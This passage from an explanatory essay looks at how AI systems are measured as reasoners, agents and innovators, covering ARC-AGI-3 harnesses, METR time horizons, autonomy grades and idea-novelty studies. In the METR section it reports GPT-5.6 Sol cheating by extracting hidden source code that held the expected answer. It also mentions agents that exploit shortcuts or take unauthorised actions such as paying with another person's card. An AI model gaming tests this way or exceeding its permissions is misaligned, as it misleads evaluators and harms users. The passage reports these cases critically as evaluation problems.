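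Even so, a system that solves nearly all of Tier 4 is surely better than almost every individual mathematician at problems of this kind, since the problems come from many specialisms. But this is an inference, and without a measured human result, nobody can say how much better Astra is, or which mathematicians are still better than Astra.

| Test | Measured human result | Best AI score at or near launch | Later AI score |
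|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists 65%, outsiders 34% (on full GPQA) | 39%, GPT-4 | Above 90% in 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | Below 10% | 37.5% without tools, November 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers 97% and 98%; online workers 64% on public tasks | About 20%, winner of a 2020 contest | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average of roughly 53% to 60% | 3%, OpenAI's o3 | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 |
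| ARC-AGI-3 | 42% of attempts finished (public games) | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None | About 5% | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra |

AI systems took longest to score well on ARC-AGI-1. Five years passed before ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3 at the lower of two computing budgets. On ARC-AGI-3, the top score rose from under 1% to its current level in less than six months, whichever of the two current figures is used.

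### Tools, memory and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for it on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how efficiently a player learns a game. Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and makes one move by pressing a key or selecting a cell. If a typical person who finishes a level needs *h* moves and the AI needs *a* moves, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, capped at 115%. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. In a game with five levels,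 finishing only the first three earns at most 40%.

The h in this formula comes only from people who completed the level. A forum commenter, momom2, objects that the foundation has set humans at 100% by definition and then penalised anything less. That is a fair criticism of the slogan that humans score 100% and AI scores below 1%, for OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. But the same formula applies to every model, so it can't explain Astra's lead over earlier ones.

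The argument about harnesses began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8%. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

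OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* wrongly compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the harder "semi-private" games that the foundation keeps for official tests.

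According to The Decoder, Chollet responded by rejecting harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that the provider offers to all its customers, provided the tester reports them along with the cost. This distinction is sensible because a score achieved with a harness full of advice about ARC-AGI-3 would partly measure the intelligence of the person who wrote the advice. In one of the foundation's own trials, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

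The foundation ran Astra in both set-ups on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the following results.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
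| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The effort setting made little difference with OpenAI's context management. It made a large difference with the standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. The foundation doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private reasons more in its visible reply, the part the standard harness preserves.

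The comparison that spread after the launch, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this and admits that TNW's earlier coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes OpenAI's harness as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW reports that it uses documented features open to any developer. Those features belong to OpenAI and work with its models, so a customer can reproduce the 99.9%, but a rival can't run its own model the same way. Other models' scores also depend on the harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

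Bloomberg's version of the reasoner criterion allows the human no tools, and it's natural to hold the system to the same rule. Astra earned both of its scores without a calculator, a search engine or a way to run code. The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and similar software for individual games. A no-tools criterion excludes those runs. The foundation notes that its human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

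The 99.9% also breaks the rule only if memory counts as a tool, and it seems wrong to count it as one. A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody would call that outside help. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play very badly, and their score would be a poor measure of their problem-solving. On this view, the 99.9% was achieved under conditions closer to the ones human players had.

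The higher figure is the relevant one for the reasoner category, provided the harness is named with it, because the category concerns what a system can do, and a system includes its memory. The 62.7% is better for comparing different companies' models, because the standard harness gives every model the same interface. Another argument for the 62.7% is that compaction is software the provider has added around the network, and the text it preserves may be more exact than anything a person remembers. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now publishes both results.

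In its run at maximum effort with OpenAI's context management, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But it cost more than people did, so a criterion that included a budget could still favour them. If the $18,800 for the 99.9% run covers the 55 semi-private games, each game cost about $340. By the foundation's figures, a human attempt cost about $13, or roughly $35 per solved game if people succeed 42% of the time and collect their $5.

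These results show that, on unfamiliar puzzle games and without tools, Astra plays better than a typical member of the public, and better than the typical person who finishes the level. They don't compare Astra with Bloomberg's doctorate holder, because nobody selected the testers for their education. The foundation declined to call Astra AGI, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

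### Whether right answers are enough

Nearly all of these tests score only the result. Some researchers think a reasoner must also reach its answers in the right way, since a system may have memorised solutions, or solution methods, that stop working as soon as the problems change.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Under this definition, skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. The ARC Prize Foundation accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

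ARC-AGI-3 measures learning efficiency by counting moves. The count is a fairly good proxy for how much experience of a new game the player needed, but it leaves out the computation behind each move and everything the model learned in training. Someone could therefore accept Astra's score and still deny that it learns as efficiently as a person, who has seen far less text and far fewer games. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games. It now acknowledges that this was wrong, since frontier models that understand a game generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

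The foundation suspects that models passed its earlier tests partly because they had trained on similar puzzles. A developer could have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. The private tasks would then be familiar to the model even if none had leaked. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the colour codes that ARC tasks use, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that.

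One way to detect such shortcuts is to change a problem in ways that shouldn't matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned 100 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K into templates and generated many versions of each with different names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions that required the same steps, and generally fell when the numbers changed. In another variant, the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In a problem about counting kiwi fruit, for instance, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Scores on these problems fell by about 65 percentage points for the weakest models and about 17 for OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest in the study.

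These results are now old, and o1-preview's smaller loss already suggested that the weakness was shrinking. The method is still useful because it shows how to test a complaint about a system's process by looking at its results. A system that relies on surface patterns should fail on versions of the problem that break those patterns. If a system keeps succeeding on problems that are new in every way the evaluator can devise, the complaint no longer helps anyone predict its mistakes. Right answers therefore seem to be enough to place a system in a category defined by solving problems as well as people do, provided that the problems are varied and unfamiliar.

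Apple researchers returned to the subject in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which attracted much more attention. Shojaee and colleagues gave models four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles and used less text, while the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limitation.

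*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied within days that the test itself caused much of the collapse. (Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing.) In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The models had to write out every move, and those of 2025 couldn't fit the longer lists into a single reply. Another puzzle, in which pairs of characters cross a river by boat, has no solution under the rules when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, but models still scored zero for not solving those versions.

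The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the versions it covers. The objection about output limits explains failures at 15 disks but not at eight, where the solution takes only 255 moves and fits within the limit. The Comment recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that generates the moves. That would separate knowing the method from carrying it out, but the method for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could produce the program from memory. A human baseline would also have helped. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, and we wouldn't normally conclude that they can't reason.

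Evaluators can also study a model's process by reading its written reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation went through 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why both models had scored under 1%. OpenAI then did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, which at first also dwelt on each move and made little progress. Much of the confusion disappeared once the harness stopped deleting the model's earlier thoughts. A trace shows how a model reasons in one set-up, so evaluators who rely on process need to consider the test conditions, just as those who rely on scores do.

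## When does a system act without user intervention?

Bloomberg describes an agent as a system that spends several days taking actions on a user's behalf. An evaluator testing for this has to consider separately the length of the task, how often a person steps in, and what the system is allowed to do without asking. Suppose a company wants a system to organise a conference trip for forty employees, which would take a travel agent three days. One system finishes the job but stops thirty times for a decision. Another never stops but can do only an hour's worth of the work. A third could do everything alone, but the finance department won't let it pay for anything. None of them meets Bloomberg's description, but better software would help only the first two, because a company rule limits the third.

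Researchers disagree about which of these matters. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey the field and find no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that follows a fixed script to pay invoices every night arguably fits OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, since it doesn't choose how to proceed. A coding assistant that chooses its own steps but asks a programmer to approve each one fits Anthropic's definition but hardly meets OpenAI's requirement of independence.

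Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree and sort the existing tests under five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time. Long jobs depend heavily on this consistency. For example, a system can't organise a conference if it forgets which hotel it booked, even if it handles each booking well.

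### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure of task length is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains how it calculates time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR would expect a system with a 50% horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

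METR first collects tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, whereas the ordinary average is five. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

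The AI system then attempts each task several times, using a harness that gives it tools, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Systems generally do worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the system's 50% horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so P is one half whatever the slope. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, so doubling a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor whether the task grows from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

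METR chooses the h and β that make a system's observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### A task of three working days

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A user who wanted it to succeed four times in five, rather than half the time, would have had to choose tasks less than a tenth as long.

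Since 289 divided by 27 is 10.7, 10.7^β must equal 4 under the formula. Taking natural logarithms gives a slope of β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585.

Three eight-hour days contain 1,440 minutes, which is 4.98 times the 50% horizon. Raising 4.98 to the power 0.585 gives about 2.56, so P = 1 / (1 + 2.56), or about 0.28. By this estimate, Opus 4.5 would have completed about 28% of three-day tasks without help, provided the tasks otherwise resembled METR's.

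The estimate is an extrapolation, based on very little data from long tasks. METR's original collection had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and even the enlarged one has none above 30 hours. Newer models also do better. The March post gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The same calculation gives it about a 40% chance of completing the three-day task.

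Whether 28% or 40% is enough depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily somebody can spot one. In a January piece for METR (2026), one of the main developers of the time horizon points out that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% before it is worth automating. METR can't currently measure a 99% horizon, because it would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every system's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

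### What the time horizon leaves out

METR rejects the common reading of the horizon as the length of time a system can run by itself, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A fast system would therefore meet Bloomberg's description only if "several days" refers to the amount of work. That seems the better interpretation, since a slow system shouldn't qualify more easily than a fast one.

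A task also counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could divide them. By the same rule, booking five hundred unrelated trips isn't a long task, even if it takes a system a week. Organising one conference is a longer task, because a delayed flight may affect the hotel, the dinner and the next morning's programme.

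Like the 80% pass mark for business travel, a 50% horizon doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are easier to hand over than most office work. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time. None of the tasks requires going back and forth with a person. According to the January note, it would therefore be unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon would replace an employee who gets ordinary feedback from a manager or could do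 the employee's whole job alone. The horizon measures task length with no interventions, so it can't show how much further a system would get if it could ask one good question.

Results also vary greatly between kinds of work. According to METR, a follow-up study found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require viewing a screen and operating a computer, partly because the models perceived images poorly. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 289 minutes to about three to seven minutes. The gap may well have narrowed since, but it matters for the agents OpenAI has demonstrated, which shop and book tables on websites designed for people to look at.

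Even within programming, the time a task takes a human doesn't always predict how hard it is for an AI system. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. The January note leaves this unexplained.

### Why METR distrusts its longest horizons

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human times for many of them are guesses.

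An experiment in the March post shows how fragile the estimate is. The analyst altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which made its record strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happens because a steep curve makes failure on a trivial task extremely improbable. When a system fails a few trivial tasks, the fitting procedure produces a shallower curve, which overestimates the system's success on very long tasks. Results from more long tasks would correct the error.

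A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. When METR removed the tasks whose statements and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

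The human times are also uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated on average, since some appear that long only because of measurement error. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR has little confidence in the correction. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes the horizons too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

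ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also found that the doubling time, or how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes all the horizons too long by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The rate of progress is therefore better established than the horizon of any particular model. However, an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if stronger professionals timed the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR.

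In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian questions METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without this assumption and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls in the two-to-30-minute range, where a small change in ability could change the horizon a lot.

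By May 2026 the collection could no longer reliably measure the best models. That month METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than by any public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

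| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. Other test results and the long-term trend persuaded METR that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the evaluation before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

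For a category that requires acting on the user's behalf, METR's usual method seems right, because a customer who asks for a working program doesn't want one that copies the answer key. But such a failure doesn't show that Sol was unable to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours is a better measure of how Sol behaved under those prompts than of what it could do. Other benchmarks may be counting such runs as successes. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project cited by Lassiter and Bent, found that agents often exploit shortcuts and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise them.

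METR published a new version of its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

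If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Astra would succeed on more than half of three-day tasks of the kind METR uses. That is decent evidence that it meets Bloomberg's description of an agent, provided a 50% success rate is enough. But if its curve of success rate against task length has the same slope as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon would be just under four hours, or half a working day.

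The same update reported weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can use a definite test at the end of a long task to detect that something has gone wrong, but when it designs an evaluation, it has to notice for itself that the idea is poor.

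### How often a person has to step in

Companies can also observe agents doing real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks without help from its staff.

| Human work required | Completed alone, March 2026 | Completed alone, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

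Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. An evaluator's opinion of these agents would therefore depend heavily on which kinds of task were tested.

If METR's formula holds here too, and typical tasks in the two bands take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was around 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This rough calculation relies on only two bands, but the October result is less than a tenth of the working week reported for Astra. The calculation also implies a doubling time of about five months, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6.

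In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He blames the need to score tasks automatically, which favours clear-cut problems over messy real work. METR's own findings support him on this point. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

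Naam's title overstates the case, though. METR tells readers that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that horizons differ between domains, so a lower figure inside OpenAI doesn't make METR's chart wrong. The lower figure does undermine forecasts that treat the chart as a measurement of jobs. OpenAI's figures may also understate what its agents can do. If OpenAI counts a run as unsuccessful whenever a researcher joins in, its failures include runs where the researcher was merely impatient or had a better idea halfway through.

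A system may also complete most of a task and still fail it. Some benchmarks give partial credit, which can greatly change the result. Lassiter and Bent describe MultiCAT-Bench, which tests whether a model calls the right software tools with the right settings. Its accuracy score is the share of tasks on which the model's response is entirely correct. Its recall score is the average share of the required calls that the model gets right. If every task needs five calls and a model always gets four right, its recall is 80% and its accuracy is zero.

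Full credit is the better measure of work without intervention, because if a system arranges a conference's flights, speakers and meals but no hotel rooms, somebody still has to finish the job. Partial credit helps estimate how much help a system needs, provided a person can easily see what is missing. The two scores tend to diverge as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes 36% of 20-step tasks without an error.

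Counting how often people step in doesn't show why they did. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The table adapts a summary of these levels from *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and adds the conference trip as an example.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | On the conference trip |
|---|---|---|---|
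| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, or approves actions beforehand | Picks each flight and tells the agent to book it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Passes control back and forth with the agent | Finds a hotel while the agent books flights |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice while the agent does most of the work | Answers questions about budgets and diets |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when a lot is at stake | Confirms the largest payments |
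| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent in an emergency | Reads the final itinerary |

Altman's agent, which works for a long time and asks for help when needed, would fit level three or four on this list. Google DeepMind's autonomy scale also uses the term "consultant", but for the machine rather than the user.

The roles describe how a person and a system work together, and reveal very little about how good the system is. An owner could put a poor booking agent at level five by not checking its work. Two agents at level three could take very different amounts of the user's time, since one might ask a single question about the budget and the other might ask about every employee's lunch. An evaluator therefore needs to record the role, the number of interventions and the time they took.

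Users' expectations affect these numbers too. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go, a problem the researchers call "prompt gambling". Users may interrupt an agent that is doing well because they are nervous, or let it carry on with a mistake because they trust it. A low rate of interruption is good evidence of ability only if somebody also checks the results.

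### What the system may do without asking

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil grade capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5. They compare a restricted system to an employee who could do a task alone but still has to ask first.

| Grade | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a result when somebody calls on it | Does a single bounded task at a person's request |
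| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, which people may act on |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a defined task | Acts under supervision, with safeguards such as approval or a way to undo its actions |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Monitors itself, adapts and runs a whole operation | Makes decisions alone under policies set beforehand |

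The assessors grade capability first, which sets the highest permission they may grant. They then choose a lower permission if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company shouldn't deploy the system in that form.

ExxonMobil has applied the scheme to two systems already in use. One finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, diagnoses their causes from the logs, and starts a job to repair them. Zheng and colleagues grade it C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates several specialised agents. They limit it to A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations, where staff review around 20,000 reports a year. It is graded C3 but limited to giving advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down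 a well.

Whether an action can be undone affects whether a system may take it without approval, even when it doesn't affect how difficult the action is. Software developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so they can let an agent make changes and inspect them later. Chemical plant operators can't take back a command once it has started a reaction, even if the command was easy to send.

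The first example also shows why the evaluator should measure length separately from capability. Each specialised agent in the drilling system normally takes only three or four reasoning steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains. The system earns a high grade for planning and coordination, although it does nothing like several days of human work. Zheng and colleagues report no success rates for either system, so C4 doesn't show how often either one finds and repairs a gap.

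Zheng and colleagues' rule that capability limits permission is sensible for open-ended work, but it doesn't suit simple machines. A thermostat would rank at the bottom for capability, yet people let it control the heating all winter without approving anything. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table caps each system's permission at its capability grade, with no exception for such cases. The evaluator can avoid the problem by setting permission for particular actions. A travel system might search for flights and hold a reservation for a day without asking, but need approval before it spends any money.

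A system that has permission to act alone may still exceed it. In several incidents in 2026, agents took unauthorised actions, so they acted autonomously but not on their users' behalf. An evaluator who checked only the finished itinerary would not notice if the agent had paid for it with somebody else's credit card. The test therefore needs a record of every action, and a run in which the system exceeded its permission should count as a failure even if all forty employees arrive on time.

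## When has a system produced a new idea?

OpenAI's short document describes an innovator as "AI that can aid in invention", and one useful suggestion to one inventor would meet that description. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, 68% had used it to develop research ideas, though this is weak evidence about scientists who don't use it. Bloomberg's stricter version requires evidence that the idea is new and worth having, and that the system supplied it.

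### New to whom

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two senses of "new" in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has ever had it before. A child who notices that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 adds up to a square number, and works out why, is creative only in the psychological sense, because the ancient Greeks already knew this.

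Both senses matter for judging an AI system. Psychological creativity is evidence of ability, because a system that keeps reaching known results by itself could probably reach some unknown ones too. But it's hard to establish for a language model, whose training data is so large that it may have contained the idea. Historical creativity depends on the public record. A single old paper can refute a claim to it, while a search that finds nothing only makes the claim more likely.

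Researchers who study creativity usually require an idea to be valuable as well as new, and Boden also required it to be surprising. Multiplying two random fifty-digit numbers is almost certainly a calculation nobody has done before, but the result is of no interest to anyone. Novelty and value need different kinds of evidence, and a test can easily measure one while appearing to measure both.

### Rating ideas before and after somebody tries them

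The easiest test is to ask experts to judge an idea. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University did this on a large scale in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A language model then put all the proposals into a uniform style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

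The reviewers gave the human proposals an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty and the AI proposals 5.64. The AI average rose to 5.81 when Si chose the best AI proposals by hand. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

The human baseline was probably somewhat low, because most of the researchers thought up their idea for the study instead of submitting one they already had. Only about 200 of the 4,000 candidate ideas the system generated per topic were distinct.

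In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the Stanford team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned proposals, some from the AI and some from humans. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

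Blind ratings of proposals therefore seem to measure how new and exciting an idea sounds, which is a poor guide to what happens when somebody tries it. These studies used a 2024 model in one field, so the scores may not apply to current systems. The difference between the two rounds is still a reason to distrust claims of innovation based only on proposals.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

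Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a proof is either valid or not. The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 had known answers, but a system can also attempt problems that nobody has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left hundreds of these. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues Erdős's problems on a website. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems in September 2026, of which 652 were still open.

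Erdős problems vary enormously in importance. Bloom had previously criticised their use as a measure of AI progress, since many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only a simple change to a well-known technique. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he therefore chose 68 conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. He admits that the choice was personal, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of his.

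To solve a problem, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each system gets one attempt, with up to 72 hours and $300 of computing. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

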